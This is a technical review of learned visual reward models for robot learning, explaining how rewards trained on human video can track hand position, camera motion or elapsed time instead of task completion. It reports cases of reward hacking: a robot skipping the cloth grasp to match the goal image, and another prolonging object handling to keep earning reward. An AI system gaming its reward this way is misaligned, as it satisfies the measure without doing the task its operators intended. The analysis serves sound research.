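# Learned visual rewards that track appearance instead of task completion

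## How a reward is learned from video, and how it can go wrong

A learned visual reward is a model that takes camera images and a goal image or written instruction, and outputs a number that engineers use to train or evaluate a robot. The number can be high even when the task is unfinished. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (Verghese and Atkeson, 2026) describes a robot that missed the handle of a microwave and pulled back anyway. The door never moved, but the learned reward for the attempt was still positive. Training on such a reward can make the robot more likely to repeat the failed motion.

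### Reinforcement learning from camera images

In reinforcement learning, a robot attempts a task many times. After each step it receives a number, the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the robot's policy to increase the total reward. The policy is a function, usually a neural network, that computes the next movement from sensor readings. Engineers often start the policy off with a few demonstrations, but after that the algorithm relies almost entirely on the reward. If hovering near a drawer handle increases the reward, the robot will tend to hover there.

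In a simulator, a reward is fairly easy to write by hand because the program has every object's position. *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training* (Ma, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) describes one for a simulated kitchen. It is a weighted sum of four terms: a penalty for the object's distance from its target pose, a penalty for the robot's distance from its own target pose, a bonus for approaching the object, and a further bonus once the object is close to its target pose. Two of the terms track the robot rather than the object, because a robot that gets no reward until a drawer moves may never touch the drawer. When reinforcement learning in this kitchen rewarded only finished tasks, the robot learned none of them. The approach bonus does limited harm here because other terms track the object separately, from exact coordinates.

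A robot in a real kitchen isn't given the coordinates of objects, so someone would have to fit sensors, or write and tune a test of success for each new task. A learned reward is meant to replace that work with one model and a camera, and household video of people seemed the obvious training data. Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022) point out in *R3M* that robot recordings are costly to collect and cover few tasks in a handful of places, whereas video of people ranges from folding clothes to cooking a meal, in homes all over the world. Human video doesn't record motor commands, which is a serious obstacle to copying movements directly, but a reward model doesn't need them because it only has to judge images.

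Most of these models use an image embedding, which is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a picture (1,024 numbers in the model from the kitchen experiments). Training gives similar pictures lists that are close together, and what counts as similar depends on how the network is trained. Nobody assigns a meaning to the individual numbers, so no single number in the list gives how far the drawer is open.

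### Three ways to compute the reward

**Goal distance.** The user supplies a photograph of the finished task, and the reward grows as the embedding of the current image approaches that of the photograph. The best-known example is VIP, short for Value-Implicit Pre-training, the 2022 model of Ma and colleagues. It uses two formulas:

S(o; g) = −‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖₂

R(oₜ, oₜ₊₁; g) = S(oₜ₊₁; g) − S(oₜ; g)

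Here o is the current image, g is the goal image and φ is the network that computes the embedding. The double bars stand for straight-line distance. Suppose the image is 10 units from the goal in the embedding before the arm moves and 8 units after. S rises from −10 to −8, so the reward for that step is 2. If the next movement increases the distance to 9 units, the reward is −1.

When the rewards are added up over an attempt, the intermediate values of S cancel, leaving S at the last image minus S at the first. This is only approximate if the learning algorithm discounts later rewards. In the planning experiments with VIP, every candidate sequence of movements started from the same image, so the planner in effect scored each one by its final image alone. The total rewards of a robot that opened the drawer and one that merely reached for it therefore differ only as much as their last images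 differ in the embedding.

VIP's training on video pushes its distance between pictures towards a measure of the time remaining before the goal. It learned from about 72,000 short clips, some 4.3 million frames, from Ego4D, a collection of body-camera footage of people cooking, assembling objects or socialising. Any stretch of a clip could serve as a training example, with its last frame as the goal. Each frame before the goal received a reward of −1, and future rewards were discounted by a factor of 0.98 per step. On that scale, a frame ten steps before the goal has an ideal value of about −9.1, and a frame fifty steps before it has one of about −31.8.

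VIP is intended to serve as both a reward and the visual input of a policy, on robots absent from its training data and without further training. The VIP paper also lists limits, including that a task must be specified by a single photograph, which rules out instructions about the order of steps. Another is that the distance VIP measures between two images is the same in both directions, so it treats closing a jar as exactly as hard as opening it.

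The same formulas work with any network that produces embeddings, even one not built to provide rewards. R3M, released in March 2022, before VIP, is the usual example. Nair and colleagues trained it on Ego4D clips and their written descriptions so that frames close in time would have similar embeddings and the embeddings would capture what the descriptions mention. They intended it as a fixed visual front end for policies that imitate demonstrations, and left its use as a reward to future work. The VIP experiments then used R3M in the distance formulas as a comparison. Poor results there are evidence against using R3M distances as a reward, but hardly any evidence against using R3M as a front end for imitation.

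**Progress from time labels.** A second construction drops the goal image and trains a model to estimate directly how far along the task is. The training target, or progress label, is the frame's position in the video:

pₜ = t / T

with t the number of the frame and T the number of the last one, so that the label runs from 0 to 1. During robot training the reward is the model's estimate, or its rise from one step to the next. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey of such methods, trace the idea to work that used demonstration time as a stand-in for progress. Its great attraction is that the labels cost nothing: every video comes with a clock.

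Elapsed time is only a loose stand-in for progress, though. In a ten-second clip of someone opening a drawer, the hand might travel for six seconds and the drawer slide during the last four. When the fingers touch the handle, the label is 0.6, but the drawer is still shut. If another person fumbles for the handle, the same moment gets a different label. Verghese and Atkeson raise this problem for a closely related method, which counts the frames left until the end. When people hesitate or break off one task to do another, the pause lowers the value of every frame before it, even though the objects were where they should have been.

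**Agreement between image and instruction.** Here the goal is a sentence. The starting point was CLIP, a model that learned from captioned pictures to give an image and a matching text similar embeddings. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a method called VLM-RM scores the robot's camera images with CLIP directly. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *LIV*, went a step further and joined CLIP's training to VIP's. In their model, Language-Image Value learning, the embedding ψ(l) of the instruction l can take the place of the goal image:

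S(o; l) = cos(φ(o), ψ(l)) / (1 − γ)

The cosine measures how closely the two embeddings point in the same direction, γ is the discount factor, and the reward for a step is again the change in S. LIV started from CLIP's weights and trained on EPIC-KITCHENS, a dataset of first-person kitchen video with 90,000 segments, 20 million frames and about 20,000 distinct descriptions. One part of the training matched the last frame of each segment to its description, and the other arranged the embeddings of the earlier frames in time order. Like VIP, LIV was meant both as a reward and as a representation for policies, and its pre-training video contained no robots. In the plotted videos, the distance to a sentence fell less smoothly than the distance to an image.

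Much of this work has since shifted to larger vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. One method, TOPReward, asks such a model whether the task is complete and uses the probability of the answer "true" as the reward. Zhang and colleagues caution that scores from models used this way, without training for the purpose, often need rescaling or a threshold before they can serve as rewards. They also describe the drawbacks of specifying a goal with a sentence or a photograph. A sentence such as "open the drawer" leaves out physical detail, such as how far to open it. A photograph includes that detail, but it also captures the viewpoint, the layout of the room and the look of the objects, and a change in any of these can change the score even if the drawer hasn't moved.

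### Task state and appearance cues

The task state is the set of physical facts that determine whether the task is done, such as how far the drawer is open or whether the lid is on the jar. An appearance cue is a visible feature, such as the position of the hand, that usually accompanies success but does not determine it. A model that relies on such a cue has learned a shortcut, which is a rule that fits the training data but fails when the cue does not match the task state. The two usually match in videos of people succeeding, so the training objectives leave room for shortcuts.

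A near-miss is a failed attempt that looks much like a success, and a false positive is a high reward for an attempt or state in which the task is not done. The microwave episode was both. Some reward for reaching the handle is not an error, as the hand-written kitchen reward shows, because a reward that rises step by step is supposed to reflect partial progress. Clearer evidence of a fault is reward that keeps coming after the grasp has failed, or a total for the failed attempt that is close to the total for a real success.

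Four appearance cues come up again and again in work on these models.

- **Hand proximity.** Someone who wants milk puts a hand on the fridge door before it opens. Someone who leans on the fridge during a conversation has a hand in the same place.
- **Camera motion.** A person with a camera on the head who is about to fill a kettle turns to the sink and bends down, and the whole picture shifts before any water runs. Glancing at the sink shifts the picture too. Verghese and Atkeson found the movement in first-person footage large enough that they subtract the average motion of the background before they measure how an object moves.
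- **Object visibility.** A cup in a cupboard comes into view when somebody opens the door to fetch it, and equally when somebody opens the door to see what is there. The start and end times of clips in the big video collections are not always accurate either, so some clips include stretches in which the object is out of sight. In those clips the mere appearance of the object may mark that the task is under way.
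- **Scene resemblance.** A table laid for four looks much the same with one fork missing. With a goal image, everything that the embedding retains counts towards the match, including the robot's own arm if it is in the photograph. For the real-robot tasks in the VIP experiments the goal was the average embedding of the last frames of the demonstrations, so the arm's final posture could enter the goal along with the object.

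Elapsed time is a fifth signal. A model that receives a sequence of frames may be able to tell how many have gone by, and if it is trained on progress labels, that count predicts the target very well. Elapsed time usually tracks task completion, but it can also pass without progress, as when a cake sits for forty minutes in an oven that is switched off. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of 114 methods, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) note that a common test of these models asks only whether later frames of a successful video score higher, so any score that rises with time passes. Some designers try to keep the model from relying on elapsed time. ReWiND, a reward model trained on robot data, marks the position of only the first frame so that the model cannot infer progress from the frame number.

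This list is provisional, and its entries overlap. For example, a hand near the handle also makes the scene look more like the end of a successful video. Liang and colleagues categorize the things that usually accompany success differently, and include motion itself and a completed manipulation. Motion fits the microwave case better than hand proximity alone, since the robot made the pulling movement without gripping anything.

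### Human video and robot data

R3M, VIP and LIV learned from video of people, but many later reward models learned mainly from video of robots. According to *Physical AI*, RoboReward's training video included natural failures, partly completed attempts, and counterfactual negatives, which are recordings paired with an instruction that the robot does not carry out. Another model, Robometer, has a dataset of more than a million recordings from 21 robot platforms, including failed or clumsy attempts. Liang and colleagues place both models in a newer generation that learns from successful and failed executions, and they place VIP and LIV among methods that measure distance to a goal.

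A finding about one group of models can fail to hold for the other for several reasons. The most obvious is whether the training data include failures. A model trained only on videos of people succeeding has seen no missed grasps, so a high score for one is less surprising from VIP than from RoboReward. Another reason is the change from human hands to robot grippers. When a model trained on human hands misjudges a metal gripper, it may have learned a shortcut from the video, or the image may be unlike anything in its training data. Scores on failed robot attempts alone cannot separate these two explanations. The second is weaker for a model trained on robots, though a new robot or room can make it plausible again.

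Camera placement also differs. When the camera is on a person's head, its movement is tied to what the person is about to do, but a fixed camera beside a robot gives no such hint. Models trained on head-mounted footage may therefore be sensitive to camera motion in a way that models trained on fixed-camera footage are not. VIP also scores one image at a time, whereas many later models use a series of frames, which gives them more evidence about what happened and makes elapsed time easier to infer.

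However, the groups are more alike than their names suggest. Large robot collections, such as Open X-Embodiment and DROID, consist mostly of successful demonstrations, and labels based on elapsed time are common with both kinds of data. If a robot-trained model gives high scores to near-misses even though its training included failures, then a shortage of failures is probably not the whole explanation. That is relevant to VIP too, but it can't be used to estimate how often VIP makes the mistake.

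Some models fall in between. VLAC was trained on a mixture of human and robot video, and CLIP on captioned pictures that were not chosen for manipulation. LIV has been tested both with and without robot data in its training. Ma and colleagues used the original LIV, which had never been trained on robot data, as the reward for a planner. The planner succeeded in 1.3% of attempts in a simulated kitchen and 29.7% in Meta-World, another set of simulated tasks. After LIV was trained further on recordings from those same environments, the success rates were 20.0% and 55.2%.

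## Why the training objective cannot tell the task from its usual signs

A network learns by adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, which measures how far its outputs are from the training targets. If two rules produce the same outputs on every training video, they have the same loss, so the loss does not favour either one. In success-only data, where every attempt succeeds, several things advance together. For example, the hand moves to the handle and pulls, the drawer opens, and time passes. A model can fit the progress labels using any of these or a mixture. Which it uses depends on other factors, such as how much of the picture each occupies and what the network's architecture detects easily.

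If the people in the videos were trying to move a hand to a spot half a metre in front of the cabinet, and the drawer came along only because they were holding it, the videos and labels would be exactly the same. No method that has only those videos and labels can determine whether the people meant to open the drawer or to move a hand to that spot.

### A drawer in five frames

This example uses made-up numbers to illustrate the mechanism. A five-frame clip shows someone opening a drawer. The hand's position along its path is h, and the drawer's opening is d, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

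| Frame | Progress label | Hand, h | Drawer, d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The model predicts progress as a·h + b·d, and least squares chooses the weights a and b that minimize the sum of squared errors. The label equals h in every frame, so only a = 1 and b = 0 fit perfectly. If a robot then misses the handle but completes the motion, h reaches 1 while d stays at 0, and the attempt ends with a score of 1.0, the same as a success.

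The hand fits the time labels better than the drawer does, because the labels rise from the start and the drawer moves only late. If the drawer had opened in step with the hand, any two weights that add up to 1 would have fitted equally well. A model that used the drawer alone would have to give frames 2 and 3 a score of 0, although their labels are 0.25 and 0.5, and this error would increase the loss. If the labels were the drawer's true opening (0, 0, 0, 0.5, 1), training on the same five frames would give the hand a weight of 0 and the drawer a weight of 1. But then somebody would have to measure the opening, and progress labels were supposed to avoid that work.

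Suppose the training data also includes one failed clip with the same hand positions, a drawer that stays shut, and a label of 0 in every frame. The weights become about 0.16 for the hand and 0.92 for the drawer. The final frame now scores about 1.08 in a success and 0.16 in a miss, so a single failed clip removes most of the false positive. But it also removes almost all the reward for approaching the handle, which a robot that has never touched the handle may need. Frames 2 and 3 are the same in both clips, with the hand on its way and the drawer shut, but their labels are 0.25 and 0.5 in the successful clip and 0 in the failed one. They now score only 0.04 and 0.08. A real network has far more than two inputs, so only experiments can show how much it gains from added failures.

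In the successful clip, the fraction of time elapsed equals h in every frame. If the model can also count frames, it can split its weight between the hand and elapsed time in any proportion and still fit perfectly.

### A related theorem

Misra, Saran and colleagues (2024) proved a similar result for a related problem in *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning*. They constructed a family of small worlds, each with the same row of on-off switches. The agent's actions control the first switch in the first world, the second switch in the second world, and so on, while all the other switches flip at random with a fixed probability. In the videos, the agent picks its actions at rates that make its own switch flip with that same probability. Video from every world is therefore statistically identical, so no amount of it can reveal which switch the agent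 controls.

A network could avoid this problem by keeping track of every switch, but the number of combinations doubles with each switch. Misra and colleagues show that any much smaller summary, if it stays fixed after training on the video, must lose information about the important switch in at least one of the worlds. An agent that relies only on that summary will fall short of the best policy in that world, however long it practises. They also give a more familiar example, a grid of identical mazes in which the agent controls the figure in just one. Recordings that include the agent's actions would solve the problem, because they show which figure responds.

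The theorem does not transfer directly to learned rewards. In the theorem, video provides inputs for a policy that later receives the true reward, whereas in VIP the video has to provide the reward itself. The theorem's distracting switches also change independently of the agent, as a passer-by or a flickering lamp would, but a person controls the hand, and the hand moves the drawer. The result therefore applies more naturally to background motion than to hand proximity. The drawer example depends on the simpler fact that the training videos never show a completed hand motion with a closed drawer.

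### Hands in the goal image

A goal-distance reward scores a robot without using progress labels, but the robot's arm can still dominate the score. When a drawer opens by ten centimetres, its front shifts across a narrow strip of the image, while the arm pulling it may sweep across a third of the image. If the embedding retains both changes, the change from the arm can easily be larger.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the arm's position contributes 8 units to the starting distance from the goal image and the closed drawer contributes 3, along perpendicular directions in the embedding. The total distance is √(8² + 3²), or about 8.5. A robot that moves its arm to its position in the goal image but leaves the drawer shut reduces the distance to 3, a gain of 5.5 units and about 65% of the full reward. A robot that opens the drawer and then returns its arm to the start finishes 8 units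 away and receives about 6%. Squaring exaggerates the imbalance, because it turns a ratio of 8 to 3 into one of 64 to 9.

Here the reward correctly measures similarity to the goal image, but that image includes the robot's arm. In the VIP experiments in the simulated kitchen, the goal image was the last frame of a demonstration, which showed the robot in its final pose. The real-robot tasks used averaged goals, which would still include the arm if it always finished in the same place. When Verghese and Atkeson tested VIP on folding a cloth, the goal image showed the gripper above the two stacked corners. A robot could match much of that image by holding an empty gripper over the cloth.

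If the goal photo shows the finished task without the robot, a visible arm adds to its distance from the current image, so a robot can still collect reward by moving out of the picture. Verghese and Atkeson's own reward instead excludes the arm by counting only the motion of points on the objects that matter for the task.

Ma and colleagues prove that if VIP's embedding distance matches the ideal value of every state, it shrinks at each step of the shortest route to the goal. They expect something similar in practice, because people in videos mostly head for their goals fairly directly. An ideal value would also give a missed handle a low score, since the robot would still have to go back and grasp it. But training enforces the match only on frames that occur in the videos. Videos of successes only have no frames in which somebody has missed the handle and pulled anyway, so the score for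 such frames depends on how the network generalises.

### What the choice of frames rewards

VIP trains on the first frame of each stretch of video, the last frame, which serves as the goal, and two neighbouring frames in between. One part of the loss pulls the first frame and the goal together in the embedding. The other part pushes the later of the two neighbouring frames closer to the goal than the earlier one. Both parts use only distances in the embedding, regardless of what changed in the picture.

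When the person with the kettle turns to the sink, the camera's direction gets closer to its final direction with every frame. An embedding that recorded only that direction would do well on the second part of the loss before any water ran. Ma and colleagues crop their training images at random, which normally discourages a network from relying on exact positions in the picture. However, they crop all the frames of a stretch the same way, as R3M's training did, so the camera's movement within the stretch remains visible.

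The goal frame may not show a finished task either. Training clips have between 10 and 150 frames, and a stretch taken from one can end anywhere, including with the hand halfway to the handle. Ma and colleagues note that a 50-frame piece of Ego4D footage may not show a complete task. The training therefore teaches the network how soon one picture tends to follow another, and progress on a task is only one of many reasons that pictures follow a regular order.

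How much harm this does depends on whether the robot's camera moves. With a fixed camera, a feature that encodes viewing direction stays constant throughout the attempt, so it adds nothing to the reward and only wastes part of the embedding. If the camera is on a moving head or wrist, the robot can change this feature, and therefore its score, by looking somewhere else.

VIP uses contrastive learning, which adjusts a network's embedding to separate pairs that belong together from pairs that do not. For each stretch of video, VIP adds three pairs of frames from other videos as examples that do not belong. Those frames usually come from another home, with different walls, lighting and worktops, so the network can separate them by recognising the room, without any information about what the person is doing.

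Misra and colleagues tested a similar shortcut in a simple grid game and in ViZDoom, a first-person shooting game. They laid ten coloured diamonds over the image, starting each episode with a new arrangement and then moving the diamonds along fixed paths. One network learned to tell whether a second frame followed the first or came from elsewhere in the data, which can be done from the diamonds alone. Reconstructions from the trained network showed the diamonds but lacked the information needed to play, and policies that used this network as their input failed completely. Policies could still learn using a network trained to predict future images, though much less well in the grid game. A third method, ACRO, which learned from recordings that included the player's actions, still performed well.

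The experiment used games with artificial overlays. The networks provided the input to a policy, and the reward came from the game. The experiment shows that a network can satisfy a contrastive loss by using the shortcut, but it does not measure how strongly VIP relies on room recognition. The room usually stays the same during robot training, and constant features cancel out when the reward is a change in distance. Scene features become a problem when the scene changes during an attempt, for example when someone moves a lamp.

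### What a pause does to the target

If someone in a VIP training clip stops for 20 frames to answer a question, every earlier frame becomes 20 steps further from the goal. The target value of a frame that would have been ten steps away drops from about −9.1 to about −22.7, although the image is the same. Frames after the pause keep their values. Discounting makes the drop smaller for earlier frames, so a frame 100 steps from the goal would drop only from −43.4 to −45.6. The errors are largest for the frames just before the pause, often when a person has reached an object and is about to act on it.

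A progress label is the elapsed time divided by the length of the whole video, so a pause changes the labels both before and after it. In the ten-second drawer clip, the hand touched the handle after six seconds, when the label was 0.6. If the person then waits five seconds before pulling, the label is 0.40 at the touch and rises to 0.73 by the time the pull begins. The hand is on the handle and the drawer is shut throughout the wait, so a model that scores single images can do no better than predict the average label, about 0.57. A model that receives a sequence can reduce its error by counting frames, which again favours tracking elapsed time over tracking the state of the drawer.

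*UR-VC* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in demonstrations by a two-armed robot that flattens and folds clothes. In one recording, the robot smooths a garment, then loses its grip and wrinkles it again, while the time label keeps rising. Across recordings, the same state of the cloth gets different labels because one operator worked faster or needed an extra attempt. The paper warns that a model may learn to predict those differences from appearance, texture or speed of execution.

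For each frame, Zhao and colleagues search other recordings for similar-looking frames, take at most one from each, and replace the frame's label with the mean of the labels they find. In a set of 150 recordings, 98% of frames had a sufficiently similar match. For 13.4% of frames, the averaged labels fell noticeably over the following 1.7 seconds or so, which time labels can never do. Zhao and colleagues had no independent measure of true progress, so only their visual examples suggest that the changes were right.

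Averaging removes errors that differ between recordings, but not errors they all share. If everyone who opens a drawer spends the first half of the clip reaching for it, the average label for "hand halfway, drawer shut" is still well above zero. The search for matching frames also uses an image embedding, so if the embedding doesn't distinguish two states of the cloth, the averaged labels won't either.

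Another approach is to stop using elapsed time as the measure of progress. In *ARM* (2026), a method for long robot tasks, people compare pairs of frames and mark whether the task has advanced, gone backwards or stayed where it was. A model trained on their answers then labels the remaining recordings. A pause counts as zero progress and a slip as negative, but the method needs some human judgement. Verghese and Atkeson use unlabelled human video but predict only how objects will move in the next step, so a hesitation distorts the reward for that step without affecting earlier ones.

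### Would more varied video help?

Variety in the training clips loosens the connection between the hand and the task. The drawer example uses one clip, while Ego4D has tens of thousands, and people open drawers with either hand, from different sides, and sometimes with a hip. Suppose the five-frame example gains a second successful clip in which someone opens the drawer with a knee, so that h stays at 0 while d and the labels are unchanged. The weights become about 0.32 for the hand and 0.92 for the drawer. A miss now scores about 0.32 instead of 1.0, but the training set still contains no failures.

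This kind of variety does not stop a model from relying on elapsed time. Elapsed time predicts the labels in both clips without error, so a model that can count frames can fit them without tracking the drawer. As long as the labels come from elapsed time and every video shows a success, adding more videos will not make elapsed time a bad predictor.

Ordinary footage also contains the opposite case, where the cue appears without the task, as when somebody rests a hand on the fridge during a conversation. VIP can train on such a clip but can't mark it as a failed attempt to open the fridge. It treats the last frame as the goal, so the clip counts as a success at reaching a closed fridge with a hand on it. Such clips may still help the network distinguish open doors from closed ones, but they don't teach it that pulling without a grip is a failure. Liang and colleagues similarly point out that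 training on more successful demonstrations can leave the boundary between success and subtle failure unchanged.

More encouragingly, Misra and colleagues also prove that when nothing in the background moves independently of the agent, two common ways of learning from video recover the true state of the world, and a policy can then learn efficiently from it. The videos don't have to show anyone doing the task, but they must be varied enough that every situation the agent could later reach appears with some minimum frequency. Gameplay footage, full of mistakes and wandering, may come close to that. A collection of successful household tasks does not, because it leaves out the missed handles and dropped cups of a robot's early training.

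The loss also permits a good solution, so a reward learned from successful video need not follow the hand. VIP's results on simulated kitchen tasks suggest that training sometimes finds a useful reward. For 8 of the 12 tasks, Ma and colleagues report a high correlation between VIP's reward and the hand-written reward from at least one camera position, with R² as high as 0.95. But the hand-written reward also credits the robot for approaching the object and for reaching its own target pose, so a score that closely followed the arm could correlate well with it. The correlation therefore doesn't show whether VIP tracks the arm or the task.

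### When the learned score is only an extra

Another reply comes from reinforcement learning theory. Engineers have long added hints to a sparse reward to speed up learning, and the hints don't have to be accurate. Ma and colleagues cite a theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell from 1999, which covers hints of a particular form. Let Φ be any function that gives each state s a number, called its potential. If s′ is the next state, the hint for that step is

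F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

with γ the discount factor. The theorem states that adding F to a reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The proof is mostly cancellation. When the hints are discounted and added up, the first step contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), and so on down the line:

F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + … = −Φ(s₀)

Only the potential of the starting state remains, and the robot can't change where it started. Every policy receives the same extra amount, so only the original reward affects how the policies rank. If the original reward is for an open drawer, the best policy still opens the drawer, even when Φ measures only the position of the hand.

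Ma and colleagues use the theorem to interpret VIP's reward. They split the change in S, the negative distance to the goal image, into two parts:

R = (1 − γ)S(oₜ₊₁; g) + [γS(oₜ₊₁; g) − S(oₜ; g)]

The part in square brackets has the form of a hint, with S as the potential, so it preserves the optimal policy, as they conclude. But that policy is optimal only for the first part, which measures closeness to the goal image in the embedding, and no term in the formula refers to the drawer. Over a long attempt, the hint's contributions cancel. This makes the hint harmless but also useless as the sole reward, because every policy would earn the same total from it. Only the first part therefore favours one policy over another, and the theorem does not show that the first part is right. If the embedding puts a missed handle as close to the goal as an open drawer, nothing in the reward distinguishes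 the two.

Adding a true reward restores the protection, with two qualifications. The first is that when attempts stop after a fixed number of steps, as robot attempts usually do, the cancellation leaves the potential of the final state in the total reward. Suppose success gives a reward of 1, the potential is the hand's position h, and there is no discounting. A robot that opens the drawer and then draws its hand back to the start receives a total of 1. A robot that misses the handle but completes the motion also receives 1. To prevent this, the engineer has to set the potential to the same value, normally zero, at the end of every attempt.

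The theorem also describes only the best possible policy, not how long a robot takes to find it. Verghese and Atkeson gave their robot 100 practice attempts per task. In that time, a misleading hint can keep a robot at the wrong spot, even if unlimited practice would eventually correct the mistake.

Learned rewards exist because a real kitchen doesn't supply a true reward. Verghese and Atkeson suggest combining a step-by-step reward with a model such as RoboReward, which would assess at the end of each attempt whether the task had succeeded. If the step-by-step reward has the form of a hint, the best policy is then the one RoboReward scores highest, even if some of that score comes from failures it counts as successes.

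## Case evidence from reward curves and failed robot runs

The training objective allows shortcuts such as tracking appearance, but a trained model may still have learned to track task completion. The simplest check is to run the model on a video of a robot and plot the reward it outputs for each frame. If the robot fails in the video, the plot can show whether the reward reflects the failure.

### Reading a reward curve

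For a goal-distance model such as VIP, the plot usually shows the distance to the goal image over time. Ma and colleagues rescale every curve to start at 1 to compare models whose embeddings have different scales. The reward for a step is the drop in distance, so a falling curve means positive reward, a flat stretch means none, and a rise, which they call a bump, means negative reward. In their recordings of a real robot, 24% of VIP's steps were bumps, compared with 32% for R3M and 44% for CLIP.

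A reward curve with few bumps is easier to learn from, because the robot rarely incurs a penalty on its way to the goal. But a measure of the arm's position alone would also give a smooth curve over a successful video.

The curve is more informative when compared with one from a failed attempt at the same task. Suppose the gripper misses a handle at frame 40 and pulls back anyway. The two curves should look alike up to that point, since the approach was the same. After frame 40, the failed attempt's curve should go flat if it tracks the door, but will keep falling if it tracks the arm.

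Some plots show value instead of reward. Value is the learning algorithm's estimate of the total future reward from a given state. VIP's network stays fixed while the robot practises, but the value estimate changes with the rewards the robot receives, so a value curve can show whether false reward has affected what the robot learned.

### A reward based on object motion

Verghese and Atkeson compared VIP with their own Motion Prediction Reward, which also learns from video of people. For each task, they collect clips with a matching label from Ego4D and EPIC-KITCHENS. Existing software outlines the relevant objects, such as the microwave, and tracks a 32 by 32 grid of points through each clip. A network then learns to predict where the points will be in the next frame. Its inputs are the current and previous frames, the positions of the points and the fraction of the clip elapsed.

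When the robot makes an attempt, the same software tracks points on the objects in its video. The reward compares each point's predicted movement with its actual movement:

rₜ = Σ max(cos(Δp̂ₜ, Δpₜ), 0)

Here Δp̂ₜ is the predicted movement of a point between two frames, Δpₜ is its observed movement, and the sum runs over the tracked points. If the network predicts that a point on the door will move left and it does, the point contributes 1. A diagonal movement, up and to the left, contributes about 0.7, and a movement straight up contributes 0. A movement to the right has a cosine of −1, which the formula replaces with 0. The implementation keeps the reward for a step between 0 and 1.

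The arm can't earn this reward without moving an object. Elapsed time is one of the network's inputs, but it affects only the predicted movement, so waiting beside a motionless microwave earns nothing. However, the formula compares only directions, not distances, so the arm can earn reward for moving an object the right way without getting it to the right place.

The robot also exploited the motion reward during testing. Completing the task ended the attempt and cut off further reward, so the robot kept handling the objects instead of finishing. Verghese and Atkeson fixed this by subtracting 1 from the reward at every step. The reward then ranged from −1 to 0, so the reward for handling an object was at most 0, the same as for having finished.

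Verghese and Atkeson correct for camera motion in the training videos by subtracting the average movement of the background points from the movement of the object points. If the background shifts 12 pixels to the left during a head turn and a drawer front shifts 15, the drawer's own movement is 3 pixels. This subtraction can't remove all the camera motion, because nearby things shift more than distant ones when the head moves sideways. They include some background points in the training so that the network learns to account for the rest.

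The robot experiments used a stationary camera for the reward images and no background correction, so they did not test whether a moving camera could earn reward. One simulated test removed the object outlines, which also made the background correction impossible. The reward became noisier and the robot learned more slowly, but the test can't separate the effects of the two changes.

### One hundred attempts per run

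The real-robot comparison used a single arm on three tasks: opening a microwave, folding a square cloth corner to corner, and picking up a folded towel to wipe coffee grounds off a counter into a bin. For each task, Verghese and Atkeson first trained a policy to imitate 10 demonstrations in which a person steered the robot. They then froze this policy and used reinforcement learning to train corrections to its movements, with either VIP or the motion reward.

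Each training run lasted 100 attempts, which took 60 to 90 minutes. Each reward was used for three runs per task, and the final policy from each run was tested 20 times.

| Task | Starting policy | After training with VIP | After training with the motion reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open microwave | 45% | 23.3% (0, 10, 60) | 76.7% (60, 70, 100) |
| Fold cloth | 45% | 8.3% (0, 0, 25) | 73.3% (65, 75, 80) |
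| Wipe counter | 40% | 21.7% (10, 25, 30) | 56.7% (45, 55, 70) |

The numbers in brackets are the individual runs' scores, worked out from the published averages and standard deviations. Each run had 20 tests, so every score is a multiple of 5%, and only one set of three scores fits each published average and standard deviation.

All nine runs with the motion reward ended above the starting policy, and eight of the nine with VIP ended below it. The exception was a microwave run that reached 60%, the same as the weakest microwave run with the motion reward. Each starting score is a rough estimate from only 20 attempts, so a measured 45% is compatible with a true success rate of about 26% to 66%. The VIP average for the microwave could be close to the starting policy's true success rate, but the two cloth runs that ended at zero are much harder to explain by chance.

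The wiping results are the least clear. The starting policy was sensitive to how the objects were laid out before each attempt, and training was unstable with both rewards.

VIP did better in simulation than on the real robot. Verghese and Atkeson trained policies on two simulated kitchen tasks for 300,000 steps, about twenty times as many as on the real robot, with eight runs for each reward. VIP matched both the motion reward and a hand-written reward at opening a cabinet, but did worse than both at opening a microwave. Verghese and Atkeson suggest that more practice lets the robot get past VIP's false rewards. However, the simulation plots show the best policy found so far, whereas the real-robot table shows the last one, so a run that learned the task and then lost it would look better in simulation.

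### The missed handle and the skipped grasp

On the microwave task, the success rate with VIP sometimes rose temporarily during training, then fell just as quickly. To find out why, Verghese and Atkeson plotted rewards and values for one successful attempt and for the attempt in which the robot missed the handle. Both rewards reflected the success. In the failed attempt, the motion reward was zero because the microwave never moved, and the value learned from it was very low after the miss. VIP still gave some positive reward, and the value learned from it remained moderate, with nothing to mark the point of failure.

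The value estimate had more information than VIP did. Its inputs included images from the robot's wrist camera and the gripper's position and opening, which might well reveal a missed grasp. But it was trained to predict future reward, so if VIP keeps rewarding the robot after a miss, an accurate estimate is positive even if the inputs make the miss obvious.

Verghese and Atkeson believe that false rewards like this one probably caused the forgetting. This is plausible, but a single plotted failure can't establish how often VIP rewarded failed attempts, or by how much. If missing the handle earns less reward than opening the door, opening the door is still the better option, but a robot with only 100 attempts may not learn that.

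The cloth case goes further than a plotted score because the robot's behaviour changed. To fold the cloth, the robot has to grasp one corner, lift it, carry it to the opposite corner and put it down. In one VIP run, the robot began skipping the grasp. It moved its gripper directly to the opposite corner and stopped there, where the gripper was in the goal image. Verghese and Atkeson conclude that VIP had responded to the robot's position instead of the folded cloth.

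Unstable training could also make a robot stop grasping, but it would not by itself explain why the robot went straight to the gripper's position in the goal image. However, the demonstrations ended at the same corner, so the starting policy already tended to finish there. Repeating the run with a goal photograph that leaves out the gripper would be a more direct test. Even so, this is the clearest case of a robot learning to satisfy a reward trained on human video without completing the task.

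### How far the comparison goes

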